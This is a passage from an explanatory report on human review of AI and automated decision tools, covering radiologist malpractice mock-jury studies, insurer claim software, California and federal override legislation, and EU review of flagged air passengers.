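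Telling participants how often the AI is wrong removed the penalty in the bleed case. It had much less effect in the cancer case, where the fall from 78.7% to 73.1% is within the margin of error. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think "AI is magic" and become more sympathetic to a radiologist once they learn that it makes mistakes. That explanation fits the 50% figure well. The 1% figure has another possible explanation. It makes the AI look very good at clearing scans, so if the AI also missed the bleed, jurors might conclude that the bleed was hard to see.

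The share of an AI tool's flags that are false depends on how common the condition is among the patients scanned. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, a study of 3,902 emergency examinations, confirmed bleeding in 176 of them, or about 45 in every 1,000. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (ICH is bleeding inside the skull) found that AI caught 95.9% of bleeds and wrongly flagged 12.65% of the scans without one. If both findings held at one hospital, the software would correctly flag about 43 of every 1,000 scans and wrongly flag about 121, so 74% of its flags would be false. At a hospital where 200 of every 1,000 scans show bleeding, the same software would produce about 192 correct flags and 101 false ones, so only 35% would be false. A defence lawyer and the opposing side could therefore accurately quote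 very different error rates for the same product.

The second experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, changed the radiologist's routine but not the AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, describes a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleeding, so the patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous when the brain is bleeding. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage and sued.

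Of the 282 participants, 142 read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 140 read that the radiologist had interpreted it once without the AI and again with it. In the first group, 106 participants (74.7%) found a breach of the duty of care, compared with 74 (52.9%) in the second. The 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but with samples this small the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points. Penn State describes participants as almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist who read the scan once, but the figures work out at 41%.

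Both studies used the same bleed case, which allows a rough comparison. When the radiologist read the scan twice, 52.9% of participants still found a breach, about the same as the 56.3% in the 2025 study when the radiologist had no AI. Reading twice therefore seems to have cancelled most of the penalty for contradicting a correct AI.

It isn't clear why reading twice helped. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. But the radiologist who read once also rejected the AI's flag, so deference is an odd explanation. Jurors may simply think that two looks are more careful than one. The study can't show whether the number of readings or their order mattered, because no participant read about a radiologist who looked twice after seeing the AI's result.

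### What the experiments leave out

In both studies, people read a short story and answered a question. They heard no expert witnesses or cross-examination and didn't deliberate with other jurors, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a real radiologist would lose a lawsuit. The comparisons between versions of the story are more trustworthy, because the researchers assigned participants at random. AJMC (2026), the website of the American Journal of Managed Care, notes that the second study can't predict real outcomes, and that nobody knows whether a double reading would help if the AI had also missed the abnormality.

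A bigger limitation is that the AI was right whenever the radiologist in these stories disagreed with it. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false flag has usually harmed nobody, so there is no lawsuit. The studies show what happens to a doctor who makes a mistake after a correct warning, but they can't show whether overriding the AI is riskier than following it across all the scans a radiologist reads.

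Neither study tested a radiologist who accepted a false flag. In the stroke case, if the software flags a bleed that isn't there and the radiologist agrees, the patient may miss the clot-dissolving drug and be left with a disability it might have prevented. A jury might blame the radiologist for deferring to the software, or it might think anyone would have been cautious. The studies therefore don't show that agreeing with every flag is legally safe.

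### Whether lawsuits push radiologists to agree

Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher at Brown and co-author of both studies, argues that the legal risk distorts decisions. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he told Penn State. Patients then have unnecessary follow-up tests, and everyone pays for them.

This plausibly describes the incentive. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a flag may be sued, while the patient and the insurer bear the cost of a needless follow-up. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the Society of Breast Imaging in which over 52% of respondents named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, where a patient's lawyer could later find them. A permanent record of this kind had a small effect in Bernstein's sham-AI experiment.

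It is harder to tell whether the incentive changes decisions in ordinary practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists at a large academic health system read for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The health system introduced an AI tool at its eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. When the tool found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with a heat map.

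In the first year with the tool, radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. Fear of disagreeing with the tool could explain the fall. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two other explanations, that radiologists learned when the tool was right or that they developed automation bias. The fall alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

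Other findings count against a strong effect of liability. Some radiologists still rejected half of the tool's positive findings after years of use, while others accepted nearly all. They worked for the same health system and presumably faced similar legal risk, so something else must explain the difference. Radiologists also agreed with the tool less often when it found a clot (84%) than when it found none (97%). If fear of overriding a correct flag dominated their decisions, they would probably reject few positive findings, although the comparison depends on how often the tool is wrong in each direction. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI's findings too little weight, the opposite of automation bias.

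The mock-jury studies support the claim that the law may penalise a radiologist's error more heavily when the AI was right. The field data don't show that radiologists agree with the AI because of this penalty. It may still affect some decisions, for instance when a radiologist is almost sure that a faint shadow is harmless and a follow-up scan would have no downside for the radiologist.

The 2026 study points to reading a scan before seeing the AI's result as a remedy, but this takes longer and conflicts with how many tools work. When software moves a flagged scan to the top of the queue, the radiologist knows about the flag before opening the images. A hospital could hide the flag until the radiologist has committed to a reading, but the radiologist could still infer it from the scan's position. An independent first reading also doesn't guarantee a good final one, as the pathologists who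 gave up correct estimates showed.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, wants legislators to change the incentive. Its delegates voted in November 2026 to seek laws that protect physicians from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. They also want vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. A month earlier, the AMA had proposed dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

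Fully protecting radiologists who override the AI would remove the penalty for disagreeing with it, but would also protect a radiologist who dismissed a correct flag without looking at the scan. Protecting only those who recorded at the time that they had checked the scan would avoid this. California law instead requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment.

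### What radiologists' own guidance adds

In 2026 the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved its first practice parameter, or professional guideline, for AI in medical imaging, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Its advice on documentation is more tentative than the medical boards'. ACR advises radiology practices to consider whether their radiologists should report the AI's output and say whether it matches their own interpretation. Some states may legally require radiologists to report the output.

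The ACR also advises against storing AI outputs permanently unless a qualified user has incorporated them into the normal report. Otherwise, the archive could hold a heat map of a patient's brain that the report never mentions. In a lawsuit, that omission could make it look as if the radiologist had ignored the flag, even if they had checked it carefully and found it to be false.

The guideline helps with verification by defining a qualified user as someone who can interpret the images without the AI and assess whether its output is valid. ACR also warns against treating triage software, which only sorts scans by urgency, as a diagnostic device unless the practice has deliberately chosen to use it that way. A radiologist who finds nothing on a scan flagged for triage has declined to confirm a suspicion rather than overruled a diagnosis, and a court should hear that difference explained.

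ACR suggests that practices may monitor both how often radiologists override a tool and whether they engage with its output at all. The clot study shows why both are necessary. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured how often each radiologist hovered the cursor over the alerts. Radiologists who hovered over about 8% of alerts and those who hovered over about 45% both agreed with the tool's positive findings 81% of the time, while the middle group, at 26%, agreed 91% of the time. The researchers think that the group that hovered least was bypassing the tool and the group that hovered most was examining its findings closely, a difference that a supervisor could not see from the override rate alone.

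It is uncertain how much weight a court would give such guidance. ACR says its documents are educational tools, not a legal standard of care, and cautions against using them in litigation. Courts have not treated that disclaimer uniformly. ACR cites a 2013 case in which the Iowa Supreme Court refused to treat one of its technical standards as a national rule on who may perform certain X-ray procedures, and a 2003 Arizona appeal in which a concurring opinion called specialty societies' published standards useful for determining the standard of care. A lawyer could therefore try to use the guideline as evidence of what careful radiologists do.

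The law on AI is even less settled. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, describes traditional doctrine as placing liability on clinicians and finds it unclear how courts should divide blame among clinicians, developers and hospitals. ACR tells practices and their physicians that both ultimately bear liability for the care they give. The pharmacy cases offer a partial guide, since judges in those cases examined what the pharmacist knew and how staff had handled a warning.

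### A useful record of disagreement

Bernstein and his co-author Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, stressed careful documentation in an interview with AJMC. A useful note can be short. This invented one concerns a patient with a suspected stroke:

> I first read this CT head without contrast at 14:06, before opening the AI result, and saw no bleeding. The AI triage tool (product, version) flagged possible bleeding in the right basal ganglia. I read the scan again at 14:10, using thin slices and last year's scan. The flagged area is a calcification. It measures about 130 Hounsfield units and is unchanged since last year, and there is a similar one on the left. There is no bleeding elsewhere, and I disagree with the flag. At 14:13, before the decision on clot-dissolving treatment, I phoned Dr A on the stroke team and reported both the flag and my reading. I recommend a repeat scan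 if the patient worsens.

The recorded times show that the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result, the fact that helped the defendant in the 2026 experiment. Without them, a patient's lawyer could argue that the independent reading never took place. An expert can use the product name and version to look up the tool's performance at that date.

The most important part is the evidence from outside the AI. Fresh blood rarely reaches 100 Hounsfield units, the measure of density on a CT scan. Last year's scan is stronger evidence, because a new bleed would not appear on it. Together, the density and the earlier scan explain why this flag is wrong. The statement "This tool gives many false alarms" would not explain that, because it applies equally to correct flags. The calcification also provides the "reasonable interpretation" that FSMB expects, because calcium and blood both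 look bright on CT.

The phone call matters because another doctor is about to act. If the stroke team can see the software's flag and the radiologist's report doesn't mention it, the team may delay treatment or start it without knowing that the radiologist disagreed. The radiologist should also avoid claiming more certainty than the images allow.

A note like this can hurt the radiologist if the patient did have a bleed, because it proves that they saw the warning and rejected it. But the software's log would probably show the flag anyway, without the radiologist's reasons for rejecting it.

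The larger objection is that these notes take time. At the hospital in the earlier example, a two-minute note for each of the 121 false flags per 1,000 scans would take about four hours. Doctors under that pressure would soon paste in the same sentence every time, as the prescribers in Riyadh did with their override reasons. But the study of three commercial algorithms found that human readers could often dismiss false flags easily, and for those a line such as "flagged area is a scanner artefact, no bleeding" is enough. A longer note is worth writing when the finding is doubtful or when a dangerous treatment depends on it.

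The same study also shows why radiologists need to look at the images even when they dismiss a flag quickly. Its algorithms flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of those but missed the other eight.

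## California's laws on software that advises insurers and hospitals

Health insurers employ doctors to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, were rejecting claims without opening the patients' files. Software called PxDx compared the procedure on each claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged pairs that weren't on Cigna's list of acceptable matches. A company doctor then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

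Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and that Cigna automatically pays most of the claims that go through it. It also said that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, although a patient may still get the bill. Cigna added that PxDx is not AI, only a simple way of sorting codes. The doctor's check is still just as important, because a list of code pairs contains nothing about the individual patient and only the doctor could have added information about the case.

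Patients sued Cigna in federal court in Sacramento in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. He was not persuaded, at that early stage, that Cigna's process satisfied insurance plans under which a medical director decides what is medically necessary. He did not decide whether Cigna had broken the law.

The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of nursing or rehabilitation a patient will need after leaving the hospital. UnitedHealth used it in Medicare Advantage, private plans that the federal government pays to cover older Americans. Families sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company relied on these estimates to cut off care that patients' doctors thought necessary. UnitedHealth replied that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge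 let two contract-based claims continue and dismissed the rest, largely because federal Medicare law displaces state-law claims.

The families' best-known figure is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That is the share of denials reversed on appeal, but according to the lawsuit only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the figure reveals little about the other denials. The reporting on UnitedHealth's staff is more relevant to overrides. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2023 that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted, which is a margin of less than five hours for a 20-day stay. Employees can in theory depart from the tool, but they will miss the target if they do so often.

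### Who decides what is medically necessary

California's first response was SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. According to BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024), the law prohibits state-regulated health plans and disability insurers from letting AI or other software decide whether care is medically necessary. A licensed physician or another licensed health professional must decide. Because the rule covers any software, an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its tool only sorts codes.

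Requiring only a signature would not have changed much at Cigna, where a doctor already signed each denial. SB 1120 also requires the professional to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum time, so a regulator would probably need the insurer's logs to show that a doctor had signed without reading.

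The law also has limited reach because federal rules govern Medicare Advantage, where UnitedHealth used nH Predict, and keep many large employers' self-funded health plans outside state insurance law. Since 2024, the Medicare Advantage rules have required insurers to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances.

### How AB 1979 lost its review requirement

SB 1120 governs insurers' decisions about paying for care, while AB 1979 covers health care providers' use of AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), by the law firm Sheppard, explains that hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed professional's ability to exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. They also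 may not use AI to perform work that legally requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in doing it. Appointment scheduling, reminders and similar uses are exempt.

Earlier drafts required more. The April version, which the California Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026) summarises, required providers to ensure two things:

- No clinical decision is based solely on the software's output.
- A licensed professional exercises independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on that output.

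The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) shows that by July legislators had deleted the ban on relying solely on software and changed "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise". If a doctor approved 50 AI recommendations without reading them, the hospital would have been in breach of the April draft, but under the enacted wording it can probably answer that the doctor was free to read them. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) doesn't describe this change clearly. It summarises the final law as requiring steps to ensure that a professional "exercises" judgment, which is closer to the April draft.

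Opponents argued that the bill was too rigid and didn't distinguish between AI that informs decisions and AI that replaces them. They had a point about the ban on relying solely on software, which covered trivial decisions as well as dangerous ones. A nurse who raised a bed rail because of an automated fall-risk score might have needed a second reason to do so. The California Hospital Association opposed the bill "unless amended" in July, but its position softened as the text did, and its *Bill Tracker* now lists the association as neutral.

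The enacted law doesn't specify how long a clinician should spend reviewing an output, what other evidence to consult, or what to write down. Boards and courts will have to decide which steps are "reasonable", and the state's medical boards will handle violations by physicians. One test would be a rule like the one at Melissa Beebe's hospital, where nurses needed a doctor's approval to override a sepsis alert. A hospital could argue that nurses can still use their own judgment under such a rule because they can ask a doctor, while a nurse could argue that the threat of discipline prevents this.

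Mia Bonta, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, cited evidence suggesting that the ability to disagree isn't enough. In a 2023 study, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they used a systematically biased model, even though they were free to reject its answers.

Newsom vetoed SB 903, which would have required licensed professionals to review and approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans and triage decisions, though only in psychotherapy. He objected that the bill was too broad, partly because it would have required professionals to approve routine screening results.

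### Software as grounds for discipline

SB 947, which Newsom also signed on 30 September, sets a clearer standard for checking software output than AB 1979, but it protects employees rather than patients. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Holland & Knight, an employer can't discipline or dismiss someone based solely on software output. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as personnel files, supervisors' reviews or the employee's work.

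SB 947 covers hospitals as well as other employers. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, quotes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system. She said that because of her hoarse voice, she had struggled with software that scores her empathy. Under the law, a low score couldn't justify disciplining her unless other evidence, such as a supervisor's review of her calls, supported it.

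SB 947 gives limited help to a nurse who overrides an alert. If hospital software ranked nurses by how often they followed its advice, the hospital couldn't discipline a nurse for a low ranking alone. But a manager who has read the patient's chart and thinks the nurse should have followed the alert has other evidence. The law restricts how an employer proves misconduct, but it doesn't stop the employer from treating an override as misconduct.

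Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025. He called its restrictions "overly broad" and its notification requirements "unfocused", the National Law Review reported.

### The protection that Newsom vetoed

AB 2575 would have directly protected clinicians who override software. *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes a statement by Liz Ortega, the Assembly member who wrote the bill. She argued that employers press health workers to defer to AI systems that may be wrong, and that workers also risk blame when they follow bad advice. The evidence of this pressure comes mostly from individual accounts, such as Beebe's, and from reporting on companies such as UnitedHealth, so it shows that the pressure exists but not how common it is.

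California's *AB 2575* (2026), as amended in June, had three main provisions. It would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely" on overriding or relying on the software, and let workers complain of retaliation to the state's Labor Commissioner. It would have required hospitals and clinics to give clinicians, on request, a list of their clinical decision support systems and information about each one's intended use, known risks and performance. It would also have removed a legal defence for developers and hospitals.

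That defence is superseding cause, the argument that a later event was decisive enough to end the responsibility of whoever made the earlier mistake. Suppose a dosing tool recommends ten times the correct dose, a nurse gives it and the patient dies. The developer could argue that any competent nurse would have overridden the tool, and that her failure to do so was the real cause. If the court agreed, the developer would owe nothing. Under AB 2575 the developer could not have made that argument, but could still have asked the jury to assign most of the fault to the nurse. California already prohibits defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, so the bill would have closed off another way to avoid liability entirely.

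The provision might have had a modest practical effect. Superseding cause is hard to establish when the later mistake was foreseeable, and research on automation bias makes it very foreseeable that some users will accept wrong advice. Hospitals are also generally liable for the negligence of nurses they employ. The provision would have mattered most to developers, and to hospitals in cases involving independent doctors.

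### The nurses, the hospitals and the governor

The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979 and AB 2575. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the association's president, Sandy Reding, said nurses catch errors every day before they reach the patient and employers want machines to overrule nurses. The union also argued that companies could otherwise scapegoat whoever had used the tool. After the veto, it said Newsom had given hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses who override unsafe artificial intelligence", according to Targeted News Service.

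The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to state senators from a coalition that included physicians' groups and health plans, objects that the bill would have given workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review. That overstates what the June text allowed, since it expressly kept workers' duty to meet the standard of care. The coalition's concern about peer review, in which clinicians assess a colleague's work, is more serious. A hospital that disciplined a nurse for ignoring a correct sepsis alert could have faced a retaliation complaint and had to prove that it was punishing poor care. Some hospitals might therefore have left dangerous overrides unaddressed.

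The letter also assures senators that clinicians "retain full oversight and responsibility" for care. This is hard to reconcile with the objection to overrides without review. A hospital that reserves the right to punish clinicians for overriding the software can't fairly hold them fully responsible for following it.

The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) listed the California Medical Association among the opponents of AB 2575 in May. Six months later, the American Medical Association's delegates voted to seek legal protection for physicians who reject AI advice. The positions are compatible, because the national vote concerned liability, while the bill also imposed disclosure duties on doctors' offices and rules on employers.

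Holland & Knight reports that Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought the "solely based on" standard was impractical and the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The Assembly committee had added the "solely based on" wording in April to address opponents' concerns. That wording also weakened the protection, because an employer that punished a nurse for both overriding an alert and filing a form late could say that the override was not the only reason.

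The objection about expertise is stronger, because someone has to assess a nurse's care to decide whether a hospital punished her for disagreeing with software or for harming a patient. But legislators could have the licensing board judge the care and the Labor Commissioner judge the employer's motive. Newsom praised the bill's goals and urged legislators to try again, but he leaves office in January 2027, so any new bill will go to his successor.

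Newsom's message did not discuss the liability provision, so his reasoning on it remains unknown, as Azra Bihorac notes in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Developers can still argue that a clinician's failure to override broke the chain of responsibility, while the mock-jury studies suggest that clinicians who override a correct output may face harsher jurors. SB 503, which Newsom also signed, will at least require developers to give hospitals documentation on intended uses, risks and performance. AB 2575 gave individual clinicians no right to request that documentation, although they must recognise when a patient falls outside a tool's intended use.

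### The federal bill and the data on who overrides

A bill in Congress, the *Right to Override Act*, would instead require employers to let health professionals promptly override an AI output when they judge that doing so is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. U.S. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 9 October 2025. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

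| | AB 2575 (vetoed) | Right to Override Act (not passed) |
|---|---|---|
| Protected choice | Overriding or relying on the software | Overriding it |
| Employer may not act | "Based solely" on that choice | "Because" of the override |
| Who investigates retaliation | California's Labor Commissioner | U.S. Department of Labor |
| Developers' defence that the clinician should have overridden | Prohibited | Not addressed |
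| Data on individual clinicians' overrides | Not addressed | Sharing prohibited, with exceptions |

The word "because" gives clinicians more protection than "solely". American courts usually read "because" to mean that the punishment would not have happened without the override, even if the employer had other reasons. The bill also lists many kinds of retaliation, including a worse schedule, a bad performance review and the loss of admitting privileges. Fines could reach $76,987 per violation and $769,870 for repeat violations.

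The federal bill also covers people whom health plans employ to decide on coverage. If an insurer punished one of its doctors for refusing to sign a batch of denials, the doctor would have a claim. AB 2575's protection from retaliation applied only to workers providing direct patient care.

Relying on the professional's own judgment partly avoids Newsom's objection, because investigators could ask whether the clinician honestly thought the override was appropriate without deciding whether it was. But it strengthens the hospitals' objection, because a sincere but badly mistaken override might also be protected. The bill also does not cover a clinician who follows wrong advice under pressure. AB 2575 would have stopped an employer from punishing someone solely for relying on its software.

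The federal bill has an unusual provision on "override data", which it defines as data on whether clinicians follow or depart from an AI's outputs, including audit logs. Employers would need a policy that prohibits sharing such data about a specific professional, or about a group small enough for others to identify its members. A hospital could report that its nurses override 60% of sepsis alerts, but not that one named nurse overrides 90%. It could still review how well the software performs. A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including union representatives, would meet every quarter to review the hospital's AI policies.

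This rule would make it harder to enforce targets like the one STAT reported at UnitedHealth, because managers need to know how closely each employee follows the tool. It would also reduce the fear that every disagreement goes on a personal record. But the same data can reveal rubber-stamping, and a hospital that can't share figures for individual doctors may struggle to notice when one accepts every recommendation within two seconds. Monitoring of the kind the American College of Radiology suggests is most useful when someone can follow up with the individual.

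Much of the bill's effect depends on what counts as sharing, which its definitions don't cover. If sharing includes a safety officer showing a department head one clinician's log, the bill would block ordinary supervision. If sharing means only disclosure outside the hospital, managers could still use the data to pressure staff, although the ban on retaliation would apply.

The bill has two exceptions. Employers may share the data when telling a patient about a decision in the patient's care, and in legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or other violations of law. A patient's lawyer could still obtain the record of an override, so the bill would do little for a clinician who worries mainly about being sued. A narrower rule could let peer reviewers see an individual's data while prohibiting managers from using it to set targets or rank staff.

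## Air passengers flagged by automated screening in the EU

EU law on air passengers is stricter than California's AB 1979, which ended up protecting a professional's ability to exercise judgment without requiring anyone to use it. When software flags a passenger as a possible terrorist or serious criminal, an official must review the case before the police receive the result. The Court of Justice of the EU, the bloc's highest court, relied on that review when it upheld the system in June 2022. The check is badly needed, as reviews in 2018 and 2019 found the software wrong about at least five of every six people it flagged, according to the Court.

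### From a booking to a hit

A passenger name record (PNR) is an airline's file on a booking. It can hold the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details, means of payment, travel agent, seat and baggage. Passengers supply much of this information themselves, and nobody verifies it. *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (European Parliament and Council, 2016) requires airlines to send these records to a passenger information unit, a law enforcement office in each participating country, 24 to 48 hours before departure and again once boarding has closed. The Directive covers flights between the EU and other countries, and member states may extend it to flights within the EU.

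The unit's software then screens every passenger. It can compare the records with databases of wanted people and objects, such as the Schengen Information System, which European police and border guards share, and Interpol's list of stolen and lost travel documents. It can also apply pre-determined criteria, or targeting rules, which describe a suspicious pattern of travel. These are meant to find suspects the authorities don't already know about, who wouldn't be in the databases. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the Directive's first years, gives examples from national authorities. A passenger might have booked through an agency that traffickers use, chosen a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would take, or packed luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay.

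A positive result from either method is called a hit. Article 6(5) of the Directive requires every hit to be "individually reviewed by non-automated means". Staff may then pass it to the police, customs or another competent authority, case by case. Article 7(6) forbids those authorities from basing a decision that significantly affects someone solely on automated processing, much as the EU's general data protection law does in other fields.

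A hit from a targeting rule is harder to check than a name match. The Commission's example of a false match is a passenger who has the same name as a wanted man. An official can often settle such a case by comparing dates of birth or passport numbers. But suppose that a rule flags people who paid cash at the last minute for a route that drug couriers use. Confirming that the passenger paid cash shows only that the software read the booking correctly. To verify the hit, the official needs information that the rule did not consider, such as a long history of family visits on the same route.

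If the official finds that a hit was wrong, the unit may keep a record of that finding so that the software doesn't flag the same person again for the same reason.

### Five wrong hits out of six

The Court's estimate that staff discard at least five in six hits is based on figures in the Commission's document. In 2018 the software flagged 0.25% of passengers, and the units passed on 0.04%. In 2019 the figures were 0.59% and 0.11%. Staff therefore discarded about 84% of hits in 2018 and 81% in 2019. The 2019 figure is slightly below five in six (83%), so "at least" is a little too strong for that year. The share of passengers flagged more than doubled between the two years, as did the number of reviews per passenger.

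At the 2019 rate, screening a million passengers produces about 6,000 hits. About 5,000 of these, or five in six, are false positives, but staff have to review all 6,000 to identify them. If each review takes ten minutes, the work takes 1,000 hours, five-sixths of it spent on people whose data should never reach the police.

If reviewers are slightly less careful, the mix of correctly and wrongly flagged passengers referred to the police changes a lot. The table is based on reviewers confirming all 1,000 sound hits, and varies only how many of the 5,000 false hits they confirm.

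| False hits wrongly confirmed | Wrongly flagged people passed on | Everyone passed on | Wrongly flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2% | 100 | 1,100 | 9% |
| 5% | 250 | 1,250 | 20% |
| 10% | 500 | 1,500 | 33% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| All (rubber-stamping) | 5,000 | 6,000 | 83% |

Even if a reviewer rejects 95% of the false hits, one in five of the people passed on has been wrongly flagged. At 98%, the reviewer would pass on 100 such people instead of 250. If reviewers wrongly confirm a fraction *e* of the false hits, the wrongly flagged share of the people passed on is 5*e* / (1 + 5*e*).

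Reviewers can also wrongly discard sound hits. People who discard five hits out of six may come to expect the next one to be wrong too, as doctors do with drug warnings. If reviewers discard 5% of sound hits, the police never hear about 50 of every 1,000. A discard rate near 83% could come from careful reviewers or from bored ones who discard nearly everything by habit and happen to be right.

The five-in-six figure is an imperfect measure of how often the software is wrong, because it depends on which hits reviewers discard. If they accept 250 false hits, the statistics will show 4,750 errors in 6,000 hits instead of 5,000, and the software will look more accurate than it is. Some units also discard accurate hits when the offence falls outside the Directive, which makes the software look less accurate.

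The police could provide better evidence because they find out more about the people they examine. But the Commission reports that police in some countries tell the units little about what happened next, citing confidentiality, data protection and open investigations. In one country, the authorities thought that reporting back on individual cases would be unlawful processing of personal data. Officials there may review hits for years without learning which of their decisions were right.

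### Why the system's legality depends on the review

The case began in July 2017, when the Ligue des droits humains, a human rights association, challenged the Belgian law implementing the Directive. Belgium's Constitutional Court then sent ten questions to the Court of Justice. As *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains, Belgium lets associations challenge a law directly, without involving a person affected by it. That matters for automated screening because a traveller stopped by customs officers may not know that software selected them.

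The Court found that the Directive seriously interferes with privacy and data protection, since it subjects everyone who flies to continuous and untargeted surveillance. EU law permits such an interference only if the measure can help to achieve a legitimate aim and goes no further than strictly necessary. The screening is usually wrong about the people it flags. The Court held in paragraph 123 of its judgment that these errors limited the screening's suitability, but that it still met the first condition because it had already identified passengers who posed a risk.

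In paragraph 124, the Court says that, given the errors, the system's appropriateness "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the later human verification. The software narrows a million passengers to 6,000, and officials are supposed to reduce those to the 1,000 who deserve attention. If the human review became a formality, the police would receive five wrongly flagged people for every person flagged correctly, and the Court's justification would no longer match what happens. The Court did not examine whether officials were reviewing hits properly. It relied on the Directive's requirement that they do so, and set out in paragraphs 202 to 213 what a proper review involves.

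Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules so that officials treat hits consistently. The unit must also have objective criteria for checking whether a hit really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the processing was free of discrimination. The unit must not pass the hit on if the review finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, or if staff have reason to believe that the result is discriminatory.

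That threshold favours the passenger, because an official needs a positive ground to confirm a hit but can discard one without proving the software wrong. Units must document both outcomes, however. Paragraph 207 requires them to keep records of all the processing involved in the advance screening, including the human review, so that they and their supervisors can check whether it was lawful. The Court didn't specify what an entry must contain, but a supervisor could hardly judge a confirmed hit unless the entry named the ground for suspicion.

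Some countries fell short of this before the judgment. The Commission found that three had not correctly adopted the rules on what the logs must record. Another did not require the logs to be made available to the data protection supervisor, and two more had adopted that requirement incorrectly. Supervisors in these countries would have struggled to examine the reviews even if officials had done them well.

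### When the official and the software disagree

Paragraph 208 requires the police and other authorities to take the human review into account and, where applicable, to prefer its result to the automated one. In practice this mostly protects passengers whom an official has cleared, because the unit should not have passed on their hits at all. The rule helps less when the software fails to flag someone it should have, because the Directive requires no review without a hit, so there is no human result to prefer. The authorities can still ask for the passenger's data later, but only if new circumstances point to terrorism or serious crime.

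Passengers have a right to challenge the processing. The Court held that, before a case reaches court, the authorities must make sure the passenger can understand how the criteria, the programs that apply them and the review criteria work, well enough to decide whether to sue. The authorities need not disclose the criteria themselves at this stage. In court, both the judge and the passenger must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs applied them. Where state security is at stake, however, the judge may see material that the passenger may not.

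The practical reason for this compromise is that a smuggler who knew exactly which bookings trigger a hit would book differently. But a general description, such as "we consider routes and payment methods", may not tell innocent travellers whether the rule misjudged them, and it helps only those who find out that there was a decision to challenge. Even so, a unit that expects a judge to read its file has a reason to write down why it confirmed a hit.

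### Why the Court excluded self-learning systems

The Directive allows screening against "pre-determined" criteria. In paragraph 194 the Court held that this word rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process". Such a system might change which features of a booking count as suspicious, or how much weight each one has.

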